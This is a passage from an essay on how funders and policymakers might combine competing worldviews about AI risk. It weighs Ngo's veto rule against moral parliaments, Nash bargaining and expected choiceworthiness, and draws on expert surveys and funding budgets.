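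Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend normalising the variance, which means rescaling each theory's scores so that every theory has the same spread of scores across the options. They argue that this is the most plausible way to give every theory equal influence. Ngo objects that the variance depends on how one lists the options. One can list a weekend in Paris as a single option or as several, such as flying there today or taking the train tomorrow, and the extra entries change the variance.

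An example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, shows how much a list can matter. A grant-maker is torn between a theory that counts the welfare of all sentient animals and one that counts only human welfare. The theories score four applications as follows:

| Application | All animals count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
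| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a local disease | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals to study migraine | −50 | 0 |

If only the first three applications arrive and the grant-maker gives the theories equal credence, normalising the variance favours eradicating the disease. Adding the rat experiments, which are not a serious contender on either theory, makes the spread of the first theory's scores much larger. Normalising then shrinks that theory's differences between the other three applications, and the cash narrowly wins. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring the spread only across undominated options, meaning those for which no alternative is better on one theory and at least as good on the other. This solves the problem with the rat experiments but not the one with the trip to Paris, because several versions of a good plan can all stay on the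 list.

Even when the schools agree on a unit, one worldview can dominate the decision. In the thought experiment Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises an astronomical reward in exchange for someone's wallet. However little the victim believes the promise, the stranger can name a reward large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Similarly, suppose we give a school 0.1% credence and it values its favourite project at ten million points. The project's expected value is 10,000 points, more than any project can get from schools that assign at most 100. Ngo worries that such a worldview would also control every later decision, even if all the others ignored the mugging.

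### The moral parliament

Ngo's alternative comes from philosophers who study moral uncertainty, the problem of how to act when one doesn't know which moral theory is right. In 2006 Nick Bostrom suggested imagining the theories as parties in a parliament, and he later developed the idea with Toby Ord. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021), Newberry and Ord give each theory delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. The delegates can trade votes and propose compromises before they vote. The delegates believe that a lottery will pick the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, so even a large majority has a reason to bargain with a small minority. In fact the option with the most votes wins, which prevents an option that almost everyone dislikes from winning by luck. Ngo describes a simpler version that keeps the lottery.

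In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing dinner. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% that the welfare of pigs matters but that of clams doesn't, 10% that both matter, and 20% that eating pork is always wrong. The theory she gives the most credence recommends pork pie. The dish most likely to be permissible is linguine with clams, because theories with a total credence of 50% allow it. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would settle on lentil curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it. A theory's number of delegates depends only on its credence, so a theory doesn't get more votes when more is at stake under it. In a parliament, the school with the ten-million-point project would have 0.1% of the votes.

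Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replace the debate with a formula from bargaining theory, the Nash bargaining solution. It selects the option *a* that maximises

[u₁(a) − d₁]^p₁ × [u₂(a) − d₂]^p₂ × …

Here uᵢ(a) is the value of option *a* according to theory *i*, pᵢ is the credence in that theory, and dᵢ is the value, according to that theory, of the disagreement point, which is what happens if the parties reach no agreement. Multiplying one theory's scores by ten multiplies the product by the same factor for every option, so the same option still has the highest product.

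*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) describes a donor, Jane, who is equally torn between a theory on which creating happy people is good and one on which creating anyone is gravely wrong. She can fund fertility treatment, contraception or bed nets against malaria. If *f*, *c* and *m* are the shares of her money that go to each, her gift scores 10f − 10c + 3m on the first theory and −10f + 10c + 3m on the second. Giving half to fertility treatment and half to contraception scores 0 on both theories, because the effects cancel out. Giving everything to bed nets scores 3 on both, and the product of the two scores, 9, is the highest available.

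If the second theory's scores are multiplied by ten, the product for bed nets becomes 90 and is still the highest. But someone who averaged the scores would now choose contraception, which gets (−10 + 100) / 2 = 45, against 16.5 for bed nets.

The disagreement point works much like the baseline in Ngo's rule, and if the two are the same, one can apply the formula to the five invented measures. The emulation programme and the open defensive tools both fail when the schools consider them separately, because each leaves at least one school worse off, and in this kind of bargaining no school accepts even a small loss. But adopting both would leave the pessimists 70 points above the baseline, the gradualists 18 and the normal-technology school 97, so all three would accept the package. Ngo's rule still excludes the tools, because under it the benefits of one measure can't offset the harm of another.

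The result of bargaining depends on which decisions people group together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. Each of her two theories assigns high stakes to a different one of these choices and low stakes to the other. If she treats the choices as one decision, she can follow each theory on the choice where its stakes are higher. If she treats them separately, no such trade is possible, and the formula's result is a coin toss for each.

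Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that she should treat any plan she can decide on now as one decision, so she would make both choices together. A legislature that votes on one bill at a time may not be able to do this.

Ngo raises a more basic objection to the parliament. Delegates have to understand one another very well to negotiate well, but the approach was supposed to help people who lack that understanding. Delegates who did have it might threaten each other, or choose their priorities based on what they expected the others to do. Ngo replies that people with different worldviews who can't understand each other may still do better by merging their policies than their beliefs. People find negotiation intuitive, and Ngo expects the method to be useful for simple, good-faith bargains over a handful of decisions.

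The reply draws on experience with real negotiators, who can speak for themselves. In an imaginary parliament, one person plays every delegate, and a funder who doesn't understand the pessimists well will misrepresent them. Inviting actual pessimists would help. Ngo's rule also requires less mutual understanding than a parliament does. The pessimists only have to name the action they favour, and the other schools only have to estimate how much it would harm them, without needing to know why the pessimists want it.

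### Expected choiceworthiness

The main rival view is that people should maximise expected choiceworthiness, and MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend it at length. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it, according to a given theory. If pᵢ is the credence in theory *i*, the best option is the one with the highest sum

p₁ × CW₁(a) + p₂ × CW₂(a) + …

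where CWᵢ(a) is the option's choiceworthiness on that theory. This is the usual calculation of expected value, with moral theories in place of the ways the world might turn out.

They argue that a decision should reflect both how likely each theory is and how much is at stake if it is true. Susan thinks the welfare of chimpanzees is as likely to matter as not. Her first option is permissible if it doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does. Her second is extremely wrong if it doesn't matter and permissible if it does. Her third is slightly wrong either way. The third option seems a sensible hedge, even though Susan is certain that one of the others is better. She would never choose it if she followed the most likely theory or picked the option most likely to be permissible. The example is a convincing objection to those two methods, but a parliament could also choose the hedge.

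MacAskill and colleagues also argue by analogy that people should maximise expected utility under moral uncertainty, because they should do so when they are uncertain about facts. Kaczmarek and colleagues doubt this because the outcomes of a bet share a unit, such as dollars, and moral theories may not. MacAskill and colleagues think that moral theories do share a unit. They treat utilitarianism with all its values doubled as a distinct theory, so the question of how two theories compare becomes one of which versions to believe. That makes the comparison meaningful, but people still need intuitions and arguments to decide how much credence each version deserves.

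MacAskill and colleagues argue that Pascal's mugging isn't a special problem for moral uncertainty. In their example, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie, and he has 1% credence in a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. On the simplest calculation, that 1% outweighs the ten lives. But Doug should also give some credence to a theory on which letting those people die is infinitely wrong, and then the calculation has no defined result. The same difficulty arises with factual beliefs, for example if one gives any credence to an infinitely good heaven that only churchgoers can enter. They acknowledge that nobody has found a wholly satisfactory solution, and they expect the best solution for factual uncertainty to work for moral uncertainty too. A funder who has to stop one school from taking over this year's budget can't wait for that solution, but a parliament offers some protection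 now.

The parliament offers protection, but its votes can go in a circle. Suppose that each of three theories has a third of the delegates. One ranks the options A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. In votes on two options at a time, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. Newberry and Ord call this a major theoretical defect, and say that nearly every method that avoids fanaticism, their term for domination by an improbable theory with huge stakes, has to accept something like it.

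Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in their 2019 draft that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness. But in the published article, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they judged it neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

These philosophers mostly address disagreement about values, while the schools of thought on AI risk disagree largely about facts. Where the schools want the same outcome and differ only on how likely it is, they measure value in the same unit, and the standard method is to maximise expected utility. In that case, Ngo's argument has to rest on the practical difficulty of merging their beliefs and the danger that one school's extreme estimates will dominate the result.

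### Looking inside the worldviews

One reader, the alignment researcher John Wentworth, objected that people can often merge worldviews. He thought the epistemic approach was wrong to treat a worldview as a black box, and that the policy approach made this worse because it ignores the reasoning behind a worldview's advice.

Ngo replied that broad worldviews can clash even where they are vague. An environmentalist who knows little about economics and a neoliberal who knows little about the environment may each still expect the details to vindicate their own outlook. Yudkowsky likewise makes no strong predictions about many individual features of AI development, but holds that no combination of them solves alignment. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, thinks some combination does. Adding both claims to one worldview produces a contradiction, but the policies that follow from them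 may be almost entirely compatible.

Wentworth would keep both claims and investigate the contradiction. In Wentworth's simplified version, Yudkowsky relies on a general constraint that rules out having two things together, and easy alignment would need both. Shah relies on the observation that a certain way of working solves most problems most of the time. Each claim holds across a wide range of other cases, so one of them must fail to generalise to alignment. Until researchers discover which, leaving the question open is more accurate than forcing an answer or averaging the two, which would discard information.

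Ngo agreed that people should look inside worldviews when they can, but pointed out that they sometimes have to act first. Ngo saw looking for a plan that fits both claims as already a form of the policy approach, and Wentworth allowed that they might not really disagree. Wentworth's advice seems right for research, but a funder who has to act before the research is finished can't follow it, except perhaps by spending some of the money on finding out which claim fails.

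### Shah's chain of approximations

Shah had raised a different objection in the thread on Yudkowsky. In Shah's view, the correct thing is to consider every possible action and take the one with the highest expected impact. People can't do this, so they make a series of approximations:

1. There are too many actions to consider, so they consider only those that more experienced people have thought of.
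2. The impact of these actions is still hard to estimate, so they do what the experts recommend. The experts disagree, so they divide their resources according to how much good they expect each expert's recommendations to do as a whole.
3. That is hard to estimate too, so they set the shares by something easier to judge, such as how reasonable each expert's past beliefs look.

On this account, combining recommendations is useful only as a shortcut. A funder who can see that an expert's favourite project would achieve nothing should not pay for it merely because the expert has earned a share of the budget. The same applies to Ngo's rule. A funder who can estimate an action's expected impact with some confidence should go by that estimate, even if one school ranks the action highly and the others don't mind it.

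Ngo didn't dispute the aim, but disagreed with Shah about what evidence should determine the experts' weights and how much the exact weights affect the outcome. Shah thought they affect it a lot.

### Predictions and advice

Ngo would weight worldviews by the quality of their advice, which can differ from the accuracy of their predictions. A worldview that rejects all extreme claims will be right most of the time. But extreme claims are the most likely to lead to extreme opportunities, so one or two mistakes could lose more than all the correct judgements gain. Conversely, a set of principles may be worth following even if we can't use it to predict which good results will follow.

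In the thread, Ngo had imagined a version of the futurist Ray Kurzweil who correctly foresees that computing power will drive AI progress, but only because he thinks everything is predetermined and individuals are powerless. This Kurzweil predicts well but has no idea which policies make any difference, so Ngo would not give his policies much money. Shah answered that there was no need to lower Kurzweil's weight, because he doesn't prefer any policy to another and so would have votes in a parliament but no reason to use them. Ngo replied that the slightest preference would then make Kurzweil cast all his votes for one policy, but added that the other delegates could probably bargain with him, since he would care so little.

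Advice is harder to check than predictions. If a worldview offers advice about a dozen fields, a person who enters only one of them can test only that advice, but can check the worldview's predictions about all twelve. Ngo therefore accepts predictions as indirect evidence about advice, but would care more about whether they were novel and pointed in the right direction than about whether the probabilities were exact. Someone who gives nanotechnology a 90% chance of arriving within a decade and someone who gives it 50% would probably both recommend working on it.

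Ngo and Shah scored, out of ten, how well different kinds of evidence indicate an expert's future impact. Shah gave past beliefs 3, the coherence of the expert's worldview 2, and the effects of past advice 7. Ngo gave coherence 5 and well-calibrated credences no more than 2. For ease of evaluation, Shah gave past advice 1 and past beliefs 5, while Ngo thought past advice was easier to judge than Shah did. Ngo argued that Yudkowsky's main effect was to get people to start technical alignment work much earlier, which both considered good. Shah agreed that the effect was probably positive, but said that Yudkowsky had also put some machine-learning researchers off the subject, and that others might have started the work without him. The scores are guesses, but they show why the two drew different lessons from Garfinkel's list of failed forecasts.

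If Ngo is right, some items on that list matter less than they seem to, because overestimating the probability of doom does little damage if the same actions would look best at a lower estimate. The 2001 forecast is harder to excuse because it was also a plan. A donor who followed it and paid Yudkowsky's team to build an AI that surpassed humans by about 2010 would have got poor value for the money.

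### Who can merge the views

The premise doesn't apply to someone who can merge the worldviews. That person can keep track of which beliefs belong together, estimate what each action would achieve, and choose by expected value. Ngo treats this approach as the ideal, and Shah takes it as his starting point.

Few people know the competing views on AI risk well enough to merge them. Even Narayanan and Kapoor, who know their own worldview from the inside, warn against mixing it with that of *AI 2027*. Ministers and most funders know neither worldview that well. They can still merge the views partly, by settling the questions where the schools share evidence and keeping the schools' recommendations separate on the rest.

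As a rough test, they can try to say which of the pessimists' claims is false and, if that claim holds elsewhere, why it fails for AI. If they can, they have done what Wentworth asks and should use their answer. Otherwise they have only an impression of how credible the pessimists are, and turning it into an average risk of, say, 23% doesn't make it better informed.

For those people the premise seems sound, but it supports parliaments and bargaining as much as it supports Ngo's rule. The rule has the advantage of needing no votes, exchange rates or negotiations, but it doesn't allow the package deals that bargaining does.

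## How often the schools' favoured actions conflict

The second premise is that the schools' best-shot actions seldom conflict. Ngo argued that people who want to influence AI can choose from millions of actions. If a government could only speed AI up or slow it down, whatever pleased one school would hurt another. With millions of options, the ones that pessimists value most are unlikely to be the ones that everyone else fears most, so Ngo expected the trade-offs between worldviews to be much smaller.

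### The many-options argument

Ngo gave no formula, but standard geometry makes the idea precise. Each action can be described by how much it changes *d* separate features of the world, such as the pace of AI progress, the number of alignment researchers and the security of AI companies' computers. A school's preferences are then an arrow in *d*-dimensional space, pointing in the direction the school would most like the world to move. If all actions take the same effort, the school's favourite is a step along its arrow. Another school values that step in proportion to cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two schools' arrows. The cosine is 1 if the schools want the same thing, −1 if they want opposite things, and 0 if the second school is indifferent to the step.

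For two arrows in random directions, the cosine averages 0 and its typical size is 1/√d. With 100 dimensions that is 0.1, so an action worth 100 points to the pessimists would typically help or harm another school by about 10. This is small, but it exceeds the tolerance of 5 points used for the five invented measures. If all directions were random, a school's favourite action would meet that tolerance this often:

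| Dimensions | Typical size of the cosine | Passes with one other school | Passes with two other schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 25% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 56% | 31% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 69% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 94% | 89% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

With 100 dimensions and two other schools, the favourite fails the rule about half the time. But if the cosine is −0.1, the pessimists can adjust their favourite so that the other school sees no harm in it, and still keep 99.5% of its value to them, because √(1 − 0.1²) ≈ 0.995. This supports the premise better than the small cosine does, because the rule allows any harmless action that a school ranks near the top, and when there are many dimensions such an action almost always exists.

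This assumes that the arrows point in unrelated directions, that no dimension matters much more than the rest, and that people can move the world in any direction they choose. The schools all want humanity to survive and prosper, so their arrows should be more alike than random ones. But they disagree on some questions because one school wants what another fears, which could make their arrows more opposed than random ones.

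A large set of options can also vary along only a few dimensions. A cap on computing power could be set at a million different levels, but they would differ only in how strict they are. Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, which received 107 responses in 2022, asked how people would feel about funding for each of 53 possible goals. Those goals may differ in only a handful of ways that the schools care about.

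### Ngo's and Shah's calculations

Ngo also used the many-options argument to claim that it matters little exactly how far people trust Yudkowsky. The test case was Shah's imagined organisation for solving Yudkowsky's health problems. Ngo supposed that its value depends mainly on whether a few key claims behind Yudkowsky's research are true, and that Yudkowsky gives them 90% while Ngo and every other researcher give them 10%. Someone who trusts Yudkowsky no more than the others uses roughly 10%. Someone else halves Yudkowsky's 90% to correct for overconfidence, gives the result 30% of the weight, and gets

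0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.205

The organisation now looks about twice as valuable as it did at 0.1. Ngo thought a factor of two should very rarely change a grant decision in a field as uncertain as alignment.

Shah replied that the schools disagree about how useful actions are, not only about which claims are true, and that these differences can be enormous:

- **Moving biosecurity money to AI.** If the chance of doom from AI is 99.99%, as Shah understood Yudkowsky to believe, preventing extinction by pandemic matters only in the one case in 10,000 where humanity survives AI. That makes the work 10,000 times less valuable. For someone who puts doom below 50%, as Shah did, it becomes less than twice as bad a use of money.
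- **Starting resources for newcomers.** Shah guessed that Yudkowsky would give a representative set of alignment papers less than a 1% chance of helping someone become an effective researcher. Shah gave it more than 50%, a difference of over 50 times.
- **The health organisation.** Shah had heard that Yudkowsky thought he could lower the risk by perhaps ten percentage points if he had more energy and better project management, and that the rest of the field could lower it by at most 0.01. This would make the organisation 1,000 times as important as all other alignment work. Shah thought it was 10 to 100 times less important.
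- **Technical work or secrecy in AI laboratories.** Shah had no figure for this one, but expected another gap of many orders of magnitude, because the two of them valued secrecy about equally and disagreed vastly about ordinary technical work.

Some of these numbers could easily change. Shah got the 99.99% figure second-hand, and took another person's doubt about it as a reason to revise it. A person at 99.99% values biosecurity 5,000 times less than someone at 50% does, but a person at 99% values it only 50 times less, and a person at 90% five times less.

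Ngo objected that Shah was deferring on each question separately and ignoring the correlations between the answers. How valuable Yudkowsky's research is depends on whether Yudkowsky is right, so nobody should take an estimate of its value from Yudkowsky and an estimate of whether Yudkowsky is right from someone else. Shah found Ngo's method "crazy". If one person is 70% confident in the case for deworming children and another is 50% confident, Ngo's reasoning would let them differ by a factor of only 1.4 on how deworming compares with giving poor people cash. Shah thought a sensible analysis has to compare two actions and allow for one to be far better than the other.

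Ngo has the stronger argument about the biosecurity example. If we give the 99.99% view 30% of the weight and the 50% view the rest, humanity's chance of surviving AI is 0.3 × 0.0001 + 0.7 × 0.5, or about 35%. Biosecurity is then worth about 30% less than it is on the 50% view alone. When people combine worldviews, a school that considers a project worthless reduces the project's value only by that school's share of the weight. The factor of 10,000 applies only to someone who adopts Yudkowsky's view completely.

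Shah has the stronger argument about the health organisation. Suppose everyone else thinks it would lower the risk by 0.05 percentage points. Giving 30% of the weight to an estimate of ten points raises the average to about 3 points, which is 60 times as much. Ngo got a factor of two partly because the other researchers in the example already gave Yudkowsky's key claims 10%. If they had given them 0.1%, as someone who sees AI as a normal technology might, the same formula would yield 0.136 instead of 0.001, which is 136 times as much. So the weights can matter a great deal for the projects Ngo's rule is meant for, which one school considers vital and the others nearly useless.

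Two schools can disagree about how much good an action would do without their favoured actions conflicting. Yudkowsky and Shah may differ by a factor of 10,000 or more on the value of the health organisation, but neither thinks it would do harm, so it passes the rule's test unless spending money counts as harm. The reading list is a harder case, because Shah could imagine each of them thinking that the other's choice would do more harm than good. The argument over biosecurity is about who gets the money, so it too is a conflict only if spending counts as harm.

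Later in the thread, Ngo and Shah discussed dividing a budget among experts in proportion to their weights. Shah pointed out that the weights still matter in that case, since lowering one expert's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 moves a fifth of the money. Under Ngo's rule, a school's weight matters only in deciding whether the school counts as credible, and one that falls just short loses all its proposals and vetoes.

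### When the schools push on the same variable

The most damaging objection to the many-options argument came from another commenter on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, who wrote that for every strategy on offer in nuclear policy, there is an argument that it might lead to nuclear war or make a war worse. The commenter said that people in AI alignment also "push the same variable in opposite directions with high stakes on both sides".

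If so, the schools' arrows are far from random. Suppose that the pessimists and another school want opposite things on speed, that speed makes up half of each arrow's squared length, and that the other half is spread over 99 unrelated dimensions. The cosine between the two arrows is then about −0.5, however many minor dimensions we add, and an action worth 100 points to the pessimists is worth about −50 to the other school.

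The pessimists could keep 71 points by leaving speed unchanged, or 87 by keeping some of the slowdown and making enough concessions on other matters to leave the other school no worse off. If speed makes up 90% of the squared length, these figures fall to 32 and 44. In that case, no harmless action is near the top of the pessimists' list, if that means at least three quarters as good as their favourite.

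Speed could well be such a variable, because a small difference in someone's estimates can change whether they want to speed AI up or slow it down. Denkenberger (2025), in *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*, gives an example. Suppose the risk of extinction from causes other than AI is 0.1% a year, that advanced AI would largely remove it, and that building that AI now carries a 10% risk. Waiting a decade adds about one percentage point of other risk, so it makes sense only if it would bring the risk from AI below 9%. Two people who agree on everything except whether that figure would be 8.5% or 9.5% will want opposite policies, though neither would think the other's policy did much harm. Their estimates would have to be much further apart for one of them to see the other's policy as a disaster.

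The schools also disagree about openness and central control. Publishing a model for anyone to run eases the concern that a few firms will hold too much power, but adds to the concern about misuse. Strict limits on who may build AI do the opposite. One voter in Denkenberger's poll accepted quite severe restrictions in principle but disliked the harsher ones because they felt authoritarian.

In a brief answer to the objection, Ngo reported not having thought much about nuclear policy, but expected that altruistic people in alignment should not spend time on a variable whose expected benefits and harms are within a factor of two of each other. This is sensible advice for a funder, who can give money to something else. But each school may think the difference is far greater than a factor of two in its own favour, in which case the benefits and harms look close only to someone who combines the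 schools' estimates. A government can't avoid the variable, since declining to regulate speed is also a policy about speed.

A variable that schools disagree about sometimes turns out to be several variables. In *All of CarlShulman's Comments + Replies*, Carl Shulman argues that if the United States slows down without an agreement that others will keep, its lead shrinks, leaving less slack for alignment work, less chance to pause when a pause would help most, and a higher risk of catastrophe. One respondent suggested that a rival country might instead gain a commanding lead and so have more slack than anyone had before, or might feel less hurry and pause too. Shulman considered both possible but less likely. Holly Elmore, an advocate of a pause, replied that his argument made much more sense against a pause by one country, whereas the campaign group PauseAI wants an international one. So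 part of the apparent dispute about speed was about whether other countries would join. That narrows the conflict with Shulman, but not with people who would consider even a worldwide halt a great loss.

### What surveys of experts show

Surveys often find broad agreement on safety measures. *New Survey* (2023), from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, asked experts about 50 possible safety practices for companies trying to build AGI and found broad support for many of them. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts in fields including AI safety, weapons of mass destruction and discrimination. They considered several measures effective, and at least 91% of them rated each measure technically feasible. Contributors to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also largely agreed on what safety researchers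 should study, though they had set out to summarise points of agreement.

This is good evidence that no-regret measures exist, and there is also a joint statement of common ground between *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*. The same evidence supports the second premise less strongly. An expert can approve of 50 practices and still put most of their hope in another that other experts would strongly oppose. Experts can also call a measure feasible without thinking it desirable. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study with 272 experts, is even weaker evidence because it concerns which risks deserve priority, not which measures do.

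Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, argue on theoretical grounds that many of the supposed trade-offs between addressing AI's present harms and addressing its long-term dangers are exaggerated. They recommend that the people worried about each reach an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law for an agreement on what to do among people who don't agree on why. Such agreements suit problems that are urgent and disputes that nobody will settle soon. One of their historical examples is the group of scientists who opposed ballistic missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s. The scientists agreed on concrete policy goals, persuaded officials, and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting such defences. But Stix and Maas look for projects that both groups already find useful, while Ngo's rule is meant for projects that only one group values.

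There is less agreement about firm limits. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but the interviewees disagreed about "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if an AI system crosses them. Almost all favoured some form of transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far a company has automated its research, and five clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits.

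Some researchers objected to red lines because they could cause harm. One said that a limit set now might turn out to cover something that is "not that big of a deal", in which case people would be harming themselves by banning progress. Others thought that enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. These researchers mostly accept that the danger is serious, so people can share the pessimists' concern and still see harm in the pessimists' remedies. The sample is small, however. The interviewers invited 182 people, and some came through personal connections.

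Officials show a milder version of the same pattern. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports a 2026 survey of 111 national security practitioners. Of those asked about AI in cybersecurity, 93% wanted some regulatory standard, with 36% preferring a mixture of federal and sector-specific rules, 31% rules for each sector, and 26% mandatory federal requirements across all sectors. Someone who prefers one of these could probably accept another. The practitioners disagreed more about nuclear command systems. Half were concerned about bringing AI into these systems and 21% took a positive view. In written answers, some wanted to cap AI's role in decisions, while others urged the national laboratories to build up their AI capability. In that field, at least, the commenter seems right that people are pushing in opposite directions.

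Two other surveys provide evidence on how many dimensions the disagreement has. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how soon people should build AGI and whether they agreed with nine statements about AI. Experts who expected AI to remain a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that people could switch off a misbehaving system, that others overstate the catastrophic risks, and that AGI should come soon. Average agreement with the statement about switching AI off was 3.4 on a five-point scale among those who wanted AGI soon and 1.8 among those who never wanted it. Field concludes that experts fall into two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent.

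If a single underlying disagreement predicts so many answers, the questions cover fewer separate disagreements than their number suggests. But Field counted correlations as low as 0.25 as links between beliefs, which leaves much of the variation unexplained. The camps differ sharply over how fast to develop AI, but much less over whether safety research is worth doing. In the whole sample, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Pessimists would therefore meet less opposition if they proposed research than if they proposed a halt.

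Denkenberger's poll placed voters on a single line of 21 positions, from subsidising superintelligence everywhere to never building AGI. Denkenberger doubted that the order would make sense to everybody. Matthew Barnett, for example, chose no regulation and no subsidy for now, but for more capable AI he favours making developers liable for harm and giving AI systems rights such as owning property. Those policies are hard to place on a line between fast and slow. Of the 39 votes, 13% were for never building AGI, 26% for some form of pause now, 21% for a pause if a particular event or threshold occurs, 31% for other regulation, 5% for neutrality, and 5% for accelerating a safer American laboratory. Hardly anyone wanted to push in the opposite direction from the pessimists, but the voters came from the effective altruism movement, where the normal-technology school has few members.

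Even people who work on existential risk sometimes favour different measures. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, from February 2026, collected answers from 59 people at a summit on the subject. Of these, 43 wanted more resources for preventing a group of humans from using AI to seize power. On preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources and those who expected it later leaned towards fewer. These answers may not indicate conflict in Ngo's sense, because, as one critic pointed out, some respondents probably assumed a fixed budget and so had to vote against something to vote for anything else. The same critic thought the people invited represented perhaps 30% of thinking on existential risk. Another critic listed MIRI, the campaigners for a pause and academic machine-learning researchers among the groups with views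 of their own, and an attendee judged that about half the groups on that list were decently represented.

None of these surveys tested the premise directly, by asking people to name their best-shot action and then asking their opponents how much harm it would do. At most, they support the view that conflict is rare over research, reporting and safety practices, and common over speed and firm limits. The two examples that Shah gave and Ngo endorsed in 2022, paying people to engage with the arguments and trying to achieve brain emulation, both avoid the contested issues fairly well. But MIRI now campaigns for a halt, which is about speed and requires a good deal of central control. The premise is therefore less secure for what the pessimists now want most than for the projects Ngo had in mind. A funder can go further down the pessimists' list to find a project that other schools would tolerate,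 but such projects are worth less to the pessimists the more their hopes depend on slowing AI down.

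## Whether the money and time spent count as harm

The third premise is that the other schools can bear the cost of one school's best-shot actions. Ngo thought the others would lose little by giving the pessimists more weight, because the pessimists would give up influence over most of a plan in return for influence over the few parts they consider crucial. Shah disagreed, because people of every worldview want money and time, and whatever one school spends is no longer available to the rest. Shah accepted that bargaining keeps the schools from wasting resources on fighting each other, but pointed out that it doesn't give them more to spend.

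In the example of the five invented measures, the gradualists' loss of 2 points from the emulation programme did not include the value of the money. Suppose the government takes a fifth of the money it has already set aside for the alignment grants and spends it on emulation. The gradualists value the grants at 100 points, so if that value is proportional to the money, they lose another 20. Their total loss of 22 points exceeds the tolerance of 5, and the programme fails. The normal-technology school values the grants at 20 points, so its loss rises from 3 to 7 and it objects too. To keep both schools within the tolerance, the programme could take at most 3% of the grant money.

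### What would have happened to the money

The opportunity cost of a programme is the value of the best other use of its resources. Ngo's rule instead measures harm from the baseline, which is what would actually have happened to the money, and that may be much worse than its best other use. If the money would have stayed in a bank account or gone to a project the gradualists consider useless, they lose nothing when the pessimists spend it, even if they can think of an excellent use for it.

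So the amount that an action costs doesn't settle whether it does harm. One has to know whose plans it displaces.

### Separate budgets

Under worldview diversification, the pessimists would pay for emulation from their own share of the budget. The gradualists would lose only the original 2 points, because that money would never have gone to alignment grants. The pessimists would bear the opportunity cost, since they would have to give up their second choice.

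Holden Karnofsky's 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy doesn't settle how large each share should be. Karnofsky argues for having several budgets on practical grounds, as well as on grounds of expected value and fairness. A funder whose staff already know a cause can expand quickly if that cause later looks more important, and can also advise donors with a different outlook. The organisation still works this way. In a late 2025 newsletter, Klemin lists worldview diversification among the concepts essential to its grantmaking.

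Separate budgets don't resolve Shah's objection, though, because a larger share for the pessimists means less for everyone else. The shares can also differ greatly from what people expect. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) describes a grant round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which divided its evaluators into a Main, a Freedom and a Fairness track. The organisers expected the Freedom track to recommend $2–4 million, but it recommended $31 million, more than the other two tracks combined.

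A school also needs a donor before it has a budget. Manifund expects Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) to provide more than half of the money that AI safety funders give in 2026. The July version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* notes that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation have been in the field for a long time. Whether a minority school can pay for the work it thinks most likely to succeed therefore depends on a small number of people.

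Lightcone Commons, a new fund that expects to grant about $45 million in its first round, comes close to giving the schools budgets of their own. It has fifteen confirmed evaluators, including Yudkowsky, Soares and Ngo, and it gives some people a budget for immediate grants that nobody else has to approve.

### Diminishing returns

The loss of 22 points was calculated on the assumption that the last dollar of grant money does as much good as the first. Funders usually pay for the best projects first, so cutting the budget removes the weakest ones. If value grows with the square root of money, 10% of a budget buys 32% of the full budget's value, and 20% buys 45%. Open Philanthropy's guess is that ten times the money does twice the good, in which case 10% of the budget buys 50% of the value and 20% buys 62%.

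| How value grows with money | Gradualists' total loss if emulation takes a fifth of the grant money | Largest share it could take and still pass |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 22 | 3% |
| With the square root | 12.6 | 6% |
| Ten times the money, twice the value | 8.5 | 10% |

Diminishing returns reduce the harm a good deal, but the programme still fails on every curve in the table. The reduction is larger when the programme takes a small share of a large budget.

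Diminishing returns also make it matter which school pays. Suppose one school controls 90% of a budget and another controls 10%, and value grows with the square root of money, with the whole budget worth 100 points to either school. Losing 5% of the total budget would leave the richer school 2.7 points worse off and the poorer school 9.3 points worse off. In Shah's example, where a school's share doubles from 10% to 20%, that school gains 13 points and a school that had the other 90% loses 5.4. Shah is right that the change is large for the school that receives the money, but the school that pays loses less than half as much.

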